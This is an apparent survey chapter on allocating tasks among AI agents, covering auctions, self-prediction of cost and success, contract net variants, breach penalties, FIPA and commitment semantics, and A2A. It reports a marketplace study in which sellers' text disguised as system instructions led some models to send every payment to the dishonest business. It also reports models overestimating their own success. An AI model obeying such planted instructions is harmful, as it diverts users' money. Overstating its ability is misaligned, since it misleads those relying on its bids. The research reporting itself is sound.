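GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when it knew the item's value. Most of the others tended to bid too low, whereas people usually bid too high. In a task auction, the equivalent of bidding too low is asking for more than the work would cost the contractor. Under second-price rules, the contractor gains nothing by doing this, and the work sometimes goes to another contractor with higher costs.

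How an auction is presented also affects the bids. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares sealed bids with a rising clock, in which the price goes up in 50-cent steps and each bidder decides at each step whether to stay in. The winner pays the price at which its last rival left, so the best strategy is the same as with sealed bids. Google's Gemma 3 bid an average of $5.30 below value with sealed bids and $0.30 below with the clock. For GPT-4o, the gap fell from $3.30 to $0.50.

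Using a clock auction to reduce bidding errors would add many messages to a contract net, since a bidder that stays in until the price reaches $40 has to answer about 80 times. Zhu and colleagues also roughly halved a bidder's errors through text alone, by setting out the possible outcomes, but prompts to think about the other bidders' beliefs made play worse overall. They deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and noted that more capable ones already bid close to their true values. The rules of a second-price auction are therefore unlikely to stop a current model from bidding truthfully.

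The right-hand column of the table is more relevant to a contractor, because nobody tells it what a task will cost. Even GPT-5-mini bid poorly when it had to allow for the uncertainty in its own estimate. The usual mistake in such auctions is the winner's curse, in which the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay. A manager that always takes the lowest bid likewise tends to pick the contractor that has underestimated the work most.

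### Can agents predict their own costs?

Language-model agents underestimate how much work a task will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on each of 500 software problems, and compared the predictions with actual runs. The agents could inspect the code and run preliminary commands before answering.

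The best correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate its token use, especially for input tokens, which made up most of the cost because an agent rereads its accumulated context at every step. Making the prediction cost less than 6% of the cost of the task for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Sonnet 4.5, but more than twice the cost of the task for two older Claude models.

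Even if agents predicted their own token use better, some error would remain, because token use varies between runs. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30. Human judgement was not much help in predicting token use either. Experts had estimated how long a developer would need for each problem, and about 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

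Differences in token use between models were steadier. On average, Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked much the same by token use on problems that all of them solved as on problems that none of them solved. A manager may therefore learn more about a contractor's relative cost from its past jobs than from its bid.

Forecasts can also change as the work goes on. *TokenCast* (2026) distinguishes predicting an agent's total token use before it starts from updating the estimate of its remaining use as it runs. A contractor could send such updates in the contract net's interim reports, but only after the manager had awarded the contract. Enforced token budgets, covered in later sections, limit the damage from a bad estimate but don't make the estimate more accurate.

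### Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

A low bid is of little use if the contractor then fails at the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its own success perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

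Over 512 such series, every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its earlier failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious and by the fifth contract was accepting about half of those offered. This raised its profits, mostly because it turned down more work, but it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

The models accepted contracts when their estimated chance of success justified it, but their estimates were too high. An auction that rewards honesty would not correct this, because an overconfident agent can bid exactly what it believes and still mislead the manager.

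Working on a task did not reliably improve models' estimates either. Barkan and colleagues also had ten models estimate their chances of success after every tool call on longer software problems. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The newest models in this study and in Bai and colleagues' study date from late 2025. Models have become far more capable since, but Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success, except in the Claude family.

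Some designs for agent markets nonetheless rely on these self-assessments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code for a contract net in which the manager scores each bid as the agent's stated confidence minus a tenth of its estimated time in seconds. The task announcement also lists cost as a criterion, but the score omits it. If confidence runs from 0 to 1, an agent that states 90% confidence and a realistic 30 seconds scores −2.1 and loses to one that claims 50% confidence and 5 seconds, which scores 0. The rule favours agents that overstate their confidence or underestimate their time, whether or not they do so on purpose.

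*Agora* (2026) describes a more careful auction. It starts with calibrated confidence, adjusted so that tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time, and subtracts a weighted penalty that combines money and delay. The penalty is set for each agent rather than each task, so no agent has to forecast its own token use. The auction needs a separate confidence query for every eligible pairing of agent and task, or up to 200 queries for 20 tasks and 10 agents.

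### Choosing among offers

Good bids help only if the manager compares them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which some language-model agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the shopping agent had to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

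When the search tool gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was.

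Shopping agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1, the least biased model, still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring building contractors.

A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these rates alone don't show a loss. But, as Bansal and colleagues suggest, the bias could help explain why longer lists led to worse purchases. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. Sellers in such a market would also have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their offers.

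The contract net's expiration time already provides a simple way to keep the order in which bids arrive from affecting the award. Ordinary code can hold every bid until the deadline and then rank them by price. The manager loses the time that Smith saved by allowing early awards, and the bids must contain figures that code can compare.

Claims about quality are harder to handle this way, because someone has to read and judge them. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses include false awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

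## Commitment to a contract and the cost of breaking it

An agent often has to answer new announcements before it knows whether its earlier bids have won. Suppose an agent with room for one task sees three announcements at once, and each bid has a one-in-three chance of winning. If it bids on one task, it has a 67% chance of getting no work. If it bids on all three, that chance falls to 30%, but it has a 26% chance of winning more tasks than it can do. *The eager bidder problem* (Schillo, Fischer and Kray, 2001) compared several strategies for this situation and concluded that none was best in every setting.

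Cautious bidding wastes capacity. Schillo, Fischer and Knabe (2001), in *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol*, considered 100 managers with one task each and 100 bidders with room for one task each. If every bidder makes a single bid, each has about a 64% chance of winning, because some managers receive several bids and others none. More than a third of the bidders stay idle, and just as many tasks have no contractor.

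### The moment of commitment

In Smith's design, a contractor commits itself when it bids, which needs no extra messages. Smith limited the risk of overcommitment by letting only idle nodes bid and by queuing any surplus contracts. But queuing doesn't help a haulier that has promised the same truck to two customers for the same morning. Sandholm's dispatch centres avoided double booking by checking each new bid against all their outstanding ones, which slowed them down.

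A contractor could instead commit when it accepts the award, as Smith's nodes did with directed awards. A refusal is then a problem if the manager has already rejected the other bidders, because they may have taken other work.

Schillo, Fischer and Knabe designed the contract net with confirmation, in which the manager sorts the bids after the bidding deadline and asks the best bidder whether it can still do the task. If that bidder refuses or does not reply before a second deadline, the manager asks the next one. When a bidder agrees, the manager awards it the task and only then rejects the others. Only the bidder that agrees has to set capacity aside, so agents can safely bid on as many tasks as they like.

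| Contractor commits itself when it | Extra messages | Extra delay before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | None | None |
| Accepts the award | 1, plus 2 for each refusal | One round trip for each refusal |
| Confirms its bid | 2, plus 2 for each refusal | One round trip, plus one for each refusal |

Confirmation adds two messages because the award remains a separate signal to start work. If each bidder has a 50% chance of still being free, the manager asks two bidders on average, which takes four messages and two round trips. If a bidder never replies, the manager waits for the whole waiting period.

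The savings are larger when contractors rely on subcontractors. Suppose ten contractors each collect binding bids from ten subcontractors before making their own bids. A hundred subcontractors then hold capacity for a job that only one of them will get. With confirmation, the manager's request passes down the chain, and nobody reserves capacity until it reaches them. If a contractor's preferred subcontractor is no longer free, an extended version of the protocol lets the contractor make a second offer based on its next choice. The second offer is binding, but the manager can still reject it if another bidder is now cheaper.

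Some tasks start long after they are assigned, which leaves time for a better match to appear. *DynCNET* extends the contract net so that agents can reassign such tasks as circumstances change or other agents come and go.

Late commitment also makes bids less reliable, since a bidder loses nothing by bidding on every task. When tasks differ in value, an agent may still have to confirm a modest one while waiting to hear about a much better one.

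### Paying a penalty to leave

Sandholm and Lesser introduced a different remedy, the leveled commitment contract, in 1995 and analysed it in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). The contract specifies the task, the price and a penalty for each side. Either side can leave without giving a reason by paying its penalty to the other. Very high penalties make the contract effectively binding, while penalties of zero leave no commitment.

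A penalty lets each side decide for itself whether leaving the contract is worth the penalty, so the two sides don't have to list the events that would release them. Their programmers may not foresee every such event, and the list would grow very quickly if combinations of events matter. If only one side can observe an event, that side may also lie about it.

Suppose a contractor stands to gain 4 from a contract and then receives an outside offer worth 9, but can do only one of the two jobs. It would gain 5 more by leaving, so it leaves if the penalty is below 5. The penalty only moves money from the contractor to the manager, so leaving raises their combined gain only if the manager loses less than 5 by having to replace the contractor.

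| Penalty | Manager's loss before compensation | Contractor's choice | Change for contractor | Change for manager | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Leaves | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | 7 | Leaves | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | Stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | Stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3, the contractor leaves even if the manager loses 7 as a result. With a penalty of 6, it stays even if the manager would lose only 2, and the two sides forgo a combined gain of 3. A penalty equal to the manager's loss would always lead to the efficient choice, but the two sides have to set the penalty before they know the loss.

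In its radio spectrum auction, the US Federal Communications Commission calculated the penalty for withdrawing a bid after the licence had sold. If the licence sold for less than the withdrawn bid, the bidder paid the difference. This protected the seller, but Sandholm and Lesser pointed out that the bidder had to decide whether to withdraw without knowing the penalty.

Penalties also help with the eager bidder problem. The agent with room for one task can bid on all three and pay to leave any contracts it can't fulfil. This raises its chance of getting work from 33% to 70%, but it has to leave about 0.3 contracts on average. If each task would earn it 10, it does better on average than with a single bid as long as the penalty is below 12.5. The managers it leaves have to find another contractor, so the penalty should reflect what that costs them.

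An agent that can leave a contract also needs to calculate less before it bids. It can bid on a rough estimate, work out its costs properly only if it wins, and leave if the contract is unprofitable. This could suit language-model agents, which tend to underestimate their token use. Schillo and colleagues objected that leveled commitment needs more complex communication and therefore more computation on both sides.

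### Why each side may wait for the other to leave

The contractor's decision becomes harder if the manager might also want to leave. If the manager leaves first, the contractor is released from the contract, pays nothing and collects the manager's penalty.

Suppose both penalties are 3 and the contractor has to decide first. If it leaves, it gets 9 − 3 = 6. If it stays, it gets 9 + 3 = 12 when the manager then leaves and 4 when the manager also stays. Staying is therefore better on average if the manager has more than a 25% chance of leaving, but if the manager stays, the contractor ends up 2 worse off than if it had left. When the two sides have to decide at the same time, both may stay in the hope that the other will leave, and they then carry out a contract that each would have paid the penalty to escape.

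In general, let v be the contract price, b the contractor's penalty, a the manager's penalty and p the chance that the manager will leave if the contractor stays. A contractor that decides first should leave only for an outside offer worth more than

$$v + \frac{b + p\,a}{1-p}$$

If the manager is certain to stay, the threshold is the price plus the contractor's own penalty. It rises as the manager becomes more likely to leave.

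Sandholm and Lesser proved that leveled commitment can benefit both sides despite this. In one example, the manager's best alternative will cost it between 0 and 100, and the contractor's best alternative will pay it between 0 and 110, with every value equally likely. Without a contract, the manager expects to pay 50 and the contractor expects to earn 55, so no price for a binding contract suits both.

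The next example has a price of 52.5, and the penalty for leaving is 30 for the manager and 20 for the contractor. The manager leaves only if its alternative costs less than 22.5. A contractor that ignored the chance of the manager leaving would accept any outside offer above 72.5, but its best strategy is to hold out for more than 87. Even so, the manager's average cost falls to about 45.8 and the contractor's average income rises to about 61.7. Both gain because they deal with each other when their alternatives are poor, but can still take an exceptionally good outside offer.

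Leveled commitment can also improve on a binding contract that already suits both sides. For example, the binding price might be 50, and the contractor might be able to earn an average of 40 elsewhere. A leveled contract could raise the price to 51, set the manager's penalty for leaving at 11, and make the contractor's penalty so high that the contractor never leaves. The contractor then gets 51 if the manager stays, and still averages 51 if the manager leaves, from the penalty of 11 and the average of 40 it earns elsewhere.

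Suppose also that the manager has a 10% chance of finding an alternative that costs 20, and otherwise finds nothing cheaper than the contract. If it finds the alternative, it pays 20 plus the penalty of 11, or 31 in total. Otherwise it pays the contract price of 51, so its average payment is 49. Both sides are better off by 1. Sandholm and Lesser used this construction to prove that both sides can gain whenever the manager has some chance of finding an alternative for less than the contractor expects to earn elsewhere. The same is true when the contractor might receive an unusually good offer. Both results assume that outside offers have a known limit, so that a high enough penalty rules out leaving.

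These gains are averages, and a single breach can still hurt one side more than it helps the other. The analysis also assumes that both sides know how likely each outside offer is. When both face uncertain offers, a contractor with mistaken beliefs about the manager's prospects can hurt the manager as well as itself.

The contractor also needs something to fall back on. Suppose it has turned down other work to take the contract and will earn nothing if the manager leaves. In Sandholm and Lesser's model, a leveled contract then can't make one side better off than a binding contract would without making the other worse off. The manager would be paying someone else for the work while the original contractor sat idle.

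### Penalties in practice

If the two sides declare their decisions one after the other, the second has an advantage. When the first side leaves, the second can stay and collect the penalty even if it had meant to leave too. In Sandholm and Lesser's solution, each side encrypts its decision before sending it and releases the key only after receiving the other side's encrypted decision.

One breach can also lead to others, and agents may repeatedly leave and remake the same contracts. Penalties that start low and rise over time discourage this while still letting agents change their minds early on. A later deadline for leaving would usually hurt the manager more, by giving it less time to find a replacement.

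Sandholm and Lesser recommended that agents choose the penalties for each contract individually. In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (2011), An and Lesser had agents negotiate the penalties, which related work had set externally. By 2001, Mitsubishi had applied leveled commitment to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

In *Contracting in Multi-Agent Systems*, Vokřínek (2013) argues that penalties belong mainly in competitive settings. Agents with a common goal can release one another from a contract without penalty when a better arrangement appears, because they all benefit from it. Competing agents need compensation when a contract is broken. They can also agree in advance on alternatives to breaking it, such as a later deadline, lower quality or handing the task to another agent.

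The *Competitive Contract Net Protocol* extends a version of the contract net based on FIPA's standards. It adds negotiation over leaving a contract and a phase for ending contracts. All such schemes need a way to make the departing agent pay, such as holding its money in escrow, which a later section covers.

### When an agent disappears

An agent may also fail to complete a contract because it no longer exists. Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015), in *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, tested five protocols for a military simulation in which agents could run out of fuel or come under attack. The tests included attacks but assumed that agents never ran out of resources.

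Noack and colleagues simulated a team of 10 to 100 software agents that had to destroy 10 to 100 stationary targets within 1,000 time steps. Any agent could act as manager or contractor, and one agent was enough for each target. The simulation destroyed either managers after they had announced a task or contractors after they had received one, depending on the test. The chance of destruction ranged from 0 to 100%, and every variation was run 1,000 times.

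Two of the protocols, the ordinary contract net and a simplified version, were close to Smith's. In the simplified version, contractors sent no final report and busy agents could bid. The extended contract net added a provisional round in which agents could revise their bids before the final allocation. In the distributed contract net, bidders sent their bids to one another and each calculated the same ranking, so the award did not depend on the manager. The hybrid protocol began as an ordinary contract net and switched to the distributed version when an agent failed to reply.

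| Protocol | Messages with 100 agents and 100 targets, no agents destroyed | Average share of tasks completed when every manager is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19,592 | 0% |
| Simplified | 20,100 | 0% |
| Extended | 40,158 | 0% |
| Hybrid | 30,108 | 87% |
| Distributed | 997,790 | 91% |

When no agents were destroyed and there were as many agents as targets, all five protocols completed more than 99.9% of tasks. The distributed version protected well against the loss of managers, but with 100 agents it used about 50 times as many messages as the ordinary contract net. The hybrid avoided most of those messages in safe conditions, but needed almost as many as the distributed version once managers began to disappear.

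The extended protocol's provisional bids brought no clear benefit. They roughly doubled the number of messages and lengthened the average negotiation from 2 time steps to 3.2. But the agents in these tests did not schedule their work, so they had little reason to revise a bid. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether provisional bids would help an agent considering several possible contracts at once.

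Under all of the protocols, if the simulation destroyed a contractor after it had received a task, no agent ever completed that task. This reflects how Noack and colleagues implemented the protocols, since a manager in Smith's design announces a task again when its contractor fails.

One proposed remedy for losing a contractor is a timeout, after which the manager would announce the task again. A short timeout could leave two contractors doing the same job if the first was merely slow, while a long one would delay the replacement. Monitoring agents, called sentinels, could detect the loss of a contractor sooner, but in a hostile environment the system would also need a way to replace lost sentinels.

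## The FIPA standard and the meaning of a promise

Penalties and confirmations work only if both parties agree on what a bid or an award commits them to. Smith could assume this agreement within a single purpose-built system, but agents from different organisations need a published standard. Researchers began to develop one around 1990.

An early standard was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh et al., 2025) dates to 1993. A KQML message opens with a word that declares its purpose, such as "tell" or "ask-if", and then gives the sender, the receiver and the content. The content "it is raining" can therefore be a statement in one message and a question in another, and the receiver can tell which before interpreting it. The message also names the ontology, or set of defined terms, that the content uses. The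 idea of a declared purpose comes from speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats utterances such as promises and orders as actions.

KQML was designed for exchanging facts and requests rather than promises. Its message types had informal definitions, so projects interpreted them differently and the language split into dialects.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association founded in 1996, tried to prevent this with formal definitions. In 2002 it had 56 members, mostly companies and universities. It published its own agent communication language in the late 1990s, followed by protocols for common kinds of exchange, including the contract net. A preliminary version of the contract net specification dates from August 2000 (FIPA, 2001), and the final standard from December 2002.

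### The contract net as a standard

FIPA (2002) described its Contract Net Interaction Protocol as a minor modification of the original. An exchange has four steps:

1. The manager sends a call for proposals, which describes the task, sets any conditions and gives a deadline for replies.
2. Each recipient either refuses or proposes to do the task on its own conditions, such as a price or a completion time.
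3. After the deadline, the manager accepts one proposal, several or none, and rejects the others.
4. Each successful bidder does the task and reports that it has finished, with or without a result, or that it has failed.

Every message carries an identifier for the conversation, so an agent can keep several negotiations apart and look back over old ones. An agent that can't interpret a message replies that it has not understood. That reply may end the exchange and void any commitments the agents made in it.

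The biggest practical change from 1980 is that the manager tells losing bidders they have lost. Smith had left these notices out, Sandholm had restored them, and FIPA made them part of the standard. FIPA also required agents that don't want a task to refuse it, whereas Smith's nodes normally stayed silent. In a net of 100 agents with 10 bidders, a task now takes 209 messages instead of 111 if the manager contacts each agent separately: 99 calls for proposals, 99 replies, 10 acceptances or rejections, and one final report.

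Under FIPA's rules, a contractor commits to doing the task when the manager accepts its proposal. This is close to Smith's version, because the proposal is already binding and the contractor can't turn down an acceptance. The eager bidder problem therefore remains. FIPA added a definite end to each offer, so a rejected bidder can treat its capacity as free again.

The deadline also matters more in FIPA's version. The manager waits until it has passed to evaluate proposals, whereas Smith's manager could award a contract early. Late proposals are automatically rejected. Waiting takes longer but lets the manager compare all the proposals that arrived on time.

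To cancel a contract, the manager starts a separate exchange with the same conversation identifier. The contractor replies either that the interaction has ended or that the cancellation failed. Smith's contractors had to stop when told to, whereas FIPA wanted an ending acceptable to both parties, which is more realistic when the contractor has its own principal. But FIPA explicitly left out the effects of cancelling actions and of nesting one protocol inside another. The standard therefore has no rule about paying for work already done or about what happens to a cancelled contractor's subcontracts.

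FIPA also published an iterated version, in which the manager can reject some bidders and send the rest a revised call. This lets managers make counteroffers, which Smith's protocol lacked. A manager that already knows which agent it wants can use FIPA's request protocol, which replaces Smith's directed award. In it, one agent asks another to do something, and the other agrees or refuses.

### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

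FIPA defined the meaning of its messages in a separate library of 22 message types. Agents did not have to support them all, but FIPA (2002) required any agent that used one to follow its definition. A definition gives a precondition for sending the message and the effect that the sender wants it to have. For agent i to inform agent j of a statement φ, the precondition is

$$B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)$$

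and the desired effect is $B_j\varphi$. Here $B_i\varphi$ means that i believes φ. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that j believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that j leans one way without being sure. In words, the sender must believe the statement and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it.

Several of the contract net's messages are special cases of this one. In an acceptance, the manager informs the contractor that it intends the contractor to do the task. In a failure message, the contractor informs the manager that it tried to do the task, failed and no longer intends to do it. In a cancellation, the manager tells the contractor that it no longer intends the contractor to do the task. FIPA distinguished this from asking the contractor to stop, and the contractor is free to ignore such a request.

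None of these formal definitions includes an obligation. Under the contract net specification, the contractor is committed once the manager accepts its proposal, but the definition of an acceptance covers only what the manager believes and intends. A contractor that changes its mind has only dropped an intention, and nothing in the definitions makes that a breach.

The definitions also assume that agents are sincere. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledged that an agent might not want to be, for example to protect confidential information, but put such cases outside the specification's scope. A manager that invents a rival bid in a second-price auction is therefore misusing the inform message, but the standard gives the bidders no way to detect it.

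### Why outsiders can't check these definitions

*Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) collects the positions of nine researchers. One of them, the computer scientist Munindar Singh, objected that if a message's meaning depends on an agent's mental state, nobody can judge from the interaction alone whether the agent has complied with the standard.

Suppose a carrier's agent informs a shop's agent that a parcel will arrive by Friday, and it arrives on Monday. The carrier's agent met the first part of FIPA's precondition if it believed the statement when sending it. The shop has only the message and the late parcel, so it can't check what the agent believed. Reading the agent's code might not settle the question either, because a program can schedule deliveries without storing anything that clearly counts as a belief. An agent built on a language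 model is no easier to check, since the shop normally sees only its messages.

The precondition can also rule out an ordinary business message. After two agents agree on a price of €5, one may want to repeat it for the record. Under FIPA's definition, it can't do so with an inform message, because it believes the other agent already knows the price.

All nine researchers agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems, in which agents have different designers and owners. Several of the nine had developed rival approaches, so their agreement doesn't show what the whole field thought. Around 2001, FIPA itself had asked for approaches based on publicly accessible facts instead of mental states. Jones, who submitted one, recalled with Artikis that some leading FIPA members were enthusiastic, but that FIPA did not follow up and kept its intention-based definitions.

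### Promises as public commitments

The alternative that Singh and others developed is the social commitment, a promise from one agent to another that both can compare with a record of events. Its general form is

$$C(\text{debtor},\ \text{creditor},\ \text{condition},\ \text{result})$$

In a social commitment, one agent (the debtor) commits to another (the creditor) that if a condition comes true, a result will too. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh contrasts this with an older meaning of commitment in AI, a single agent's attachment to its own plan or belief. A social commitment can exist regardless of what either agent believes or intends.

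*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a merchant that sends a customer a quote. The quote commits the merchant to ship the goods within five days of payment if the customer pays at least 90% of the amount due within ten days of the quote. In the table, the merchant sends the quote on 1 March. The first three rows follow a sale that goes to plan, and the others show different ways it could go.

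| Event | State of the commitment | Is the merchant in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant sends the quote on 1 March | Created | No |
| The customer pays on 8 March | Detached, so the merchant must ship before 13 March | No |
| The merchant ships on 12 March | Discharged | No |
| The customer pays on 8 March, but the merchant has not shipped by 13 March | Violated | Yes |
| The customer has not paid by 11 March | Expired | No |
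| The merchant withdraws on 5 March, before any payment | Cancelled | No |
| The merchant withdraws on 9 March, after payment | Cancelled | Yes |
| The customer frees the merchant from its promise on 9 March | Released | No |

A commitment is detached once its condition has come true, and the debtor then owes the result unconditionally. Under Singh's test, an agent complies if no exchange ends with it as the debtor of a detached commitment that it has not discharged. A release passes this test because the creditor gives up its claim.

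An observer can apply the test to a log of dated messages by looking for a quote, a payment that meets its terms, and a missing shipment. Chopra and Singh translated commitments into database queries that do this. A company could run such a query on its business records to list every overdue shipment, without knowing what the merchant's agent believed.

The records must be detailed enough to match each shipment to a payment. A bare promise to deliver if paid does not specify the goods or the price. Chopra and Singh also show that a formula in which any payment triggers delivery of any item would oblige the merchant to deliver every possible item. They therefore gave each quote, order, payment and shipment an identifier, and had later records refer to earlier ones. Without these references, one shipment could appear to settle two orders.

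The commitment in the table binds only the merchant. If the merchant ships before the customer pays, it has discharged its commitment, but the customer owes nothing unless it has made its own commitment. In another of Chopra and Singh's examples, the customer commits to pay within ten days of shipment if the merchant ships within five days of the order.

One commitment can also depend on the violation of another. Chopra and Singh have the merchant also promise a 110% refund if it violates its first promise. This refund compensates the customer for a breach, whereas a party that pays the penalty in a leveled commitment contract is entitled to leave the contract.

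Either side can transfer its role. The merchant can delegate its commitment to a courier, which becomes the new debtor, and the customer can assign its claim to another agent, which becomes the new creditor. The creditor may not be the party that benefits. If a courier promises a merchant that it will deliver a package to a customer, the merchant is the creditor, so the merchant, not the customer, can release the courier.

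Commitments can also give the contract net's messages a meaning that outsiders can check. A proposal commits the contractor to do the task if the manager accepts. Acceptance detaches the commitment, making it unconditional, and completing the task discharges it. If the contractor reports failure and can no longer complete the task, it has violated the commitment. A2A also gives each task a state, but its states track the progress of the work rather than what each side owes.

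A contractor's report that the task is complete may be false. Singh distinguishes a practical commitment, to bring something about, from a dialectical commitment, to the truth of a claim. A contractor that reports success makes a dialectical commitment, so the manager can hold it accountable for the claim if the work is unfinished.

### What commitments leave unsettled

The messages show who is in breach only if they record the relevant events accurately. A shipping notice does not prove that the box contained the right goods, and an outside observer may have no record of the payment.

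Messages can also arrive late or cross on the way. If a customer sends a payment notice just before the deadline and the merchant receives it just after, the customer may conclude that the merchant has to ship, while the merchant concludes that the quote has expired. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) proposed messaging patterns and weak constraints on agents' behaviour that keep the two sides in agreement despite such delays.

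Even some researchers who rejected FIPA's definitions had doubts about commitments. In the collection by Chopra and colleagues, Dignum argues that commitments only move the problem, because people can know what an agent owes without knowing what it will do. Chopra replies that commitments serve to establish whether an agent has failed to comply, and that sanctions are a separate matter. This answers the objection for detecting a breach, but a customer also wants some reason to expect delivery, which has to come from something else, such as a refund, the merchant's reputation or a marketplace that penalises sellers.

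Bentahar makes a different objection, that an agent can keep all its promises and still break a rule it never promised to follow. A later section on norms covers such rules, which bind whole groups.

Jones and Artikis doubt that every message is a kind of promise. They accept that promising and ordering create commitments, but think a statement such as "it is raining" depends on a shared convention that such statements are reliable. This disagreement matters less for contracts, because proposals and acceptances do create commitments.

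### Why FIPA's standard found little use

FIPA's language never became common on the open web, and later surveys give different reasons. Ehtesham and colleagues blame complex ontology management and verbose XML encodings, which they say limited the language mainly to academic and defence projects. They cite no evidence for this.

The encoding is an unlikely cause. The examples in FIPA's 2002 library use a plain-text notation of nested brackets, and FIPA also standardised a compact binary format. Ehtesham and colleagues make a similar complaint about KQML, but KQML messages also used nested brackets, and the language appeared about five years before XML became a standard. Many companies adopted web services that exchanged XML messages in the early 2000s, so verbosity alone did not deter them.

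Petrova and colleagues point to a mismatch between FIPA and the web. FIPA's agents held conversations in which each message depended on earlier ones, while web servers normally treat each request separately. Developers built gateways between FIPA agents and web services, which suggests that the mismatch was real but that they could work around it. The claim that it kept companies away from FIPA is plausible, but it is inferred from the two designs rather than from evidence of what companies decided.

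There is better evidence for the lack of a shared vocabulary. Petrova and colleagues report that in experiments such as Agentcities, even agents that complied with the standard needed agreements outside the protocol before they could work together. One of FIPA's own examples suggests why. A buyer asks for offers to sell 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10, using an ontology called "fruit-market". The message names the ontology but does not include it, so an agent that doesn't recognise the name can only reply that it has not understood.

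Singh argues that a larger set of standard message types would not solve this, because the same message means different things in different settings. A price quote in a shop is usually a firm offer, while one in a stock market may only report the last trade. In Singh's view, each community of users has to define its own messages, and researchers should standardise how communities do this.

The formal definitions may have mattered less to developers than the criticism of them suggests. JADE, the most widely deployed platform for FIPA agents, provided message types based on FIPA's but did not implement their definitions. Chopra and colleagues presume that the definitions were too hard to implement. JADE's users did not have to deal with the logic of beliefs and intentions, so that logic is unlikely to have driven them away. But without an implementation, the definitions also could not give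 messages on JADE a common meaning.

None of these surveys compares companies that adopted FIPA's standard with companies that rejected it, so they can't establish which cause mattered most. Petrova and colleagues' broader explanation is that the agents of the time were not capable enough to be worth connecting, which would apply to any standard. It could also explain why commitments did not spread quickly even though they were easier to check. By 2013, researchers had used commitments to model car insurance claims and foreign exchange transactions, but Chopra and colleagues still found almost no software for running such systems.

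## How A2A and MCP hand over a task

FIPA's agents lacked a shared vocabulary, but language models can read a task in ordinary English. Designers of today's protocols have therefore concentrated on how one program finds another, logs in, hands over work and follows its progress.

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, two months after launching it. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The project released version 1.0, its first stable version, in March 2026. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs, on 17 August 2026.

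### Reading an Agent Card

In the earlier example, a manufacturer's agent needs a repair manual translated. In A2A's terms, this agent is the client, and the translation agent runs on a server. The client first reads the translation agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on the provider's web domain.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the official A2A 1.0 definitions, which require an agent's card to give its name, a description, a version number, the file formats it handles, at least one address and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and some tags, and may include example requests. The card can specify how clients must log in. An agent may offer several addresses for different message formats, and the client uses the first one it supports.

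A2A does not define what any skill means. One agent tagged "translation" might handle repair manuals and another only restaurant menus. The client therefore has to match a task to a skill either by calling a language model or by following routing rules its developer wrote, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the same guide. A2A also has no standard directory of agents, so the client needs some other way to learn which domains to check.

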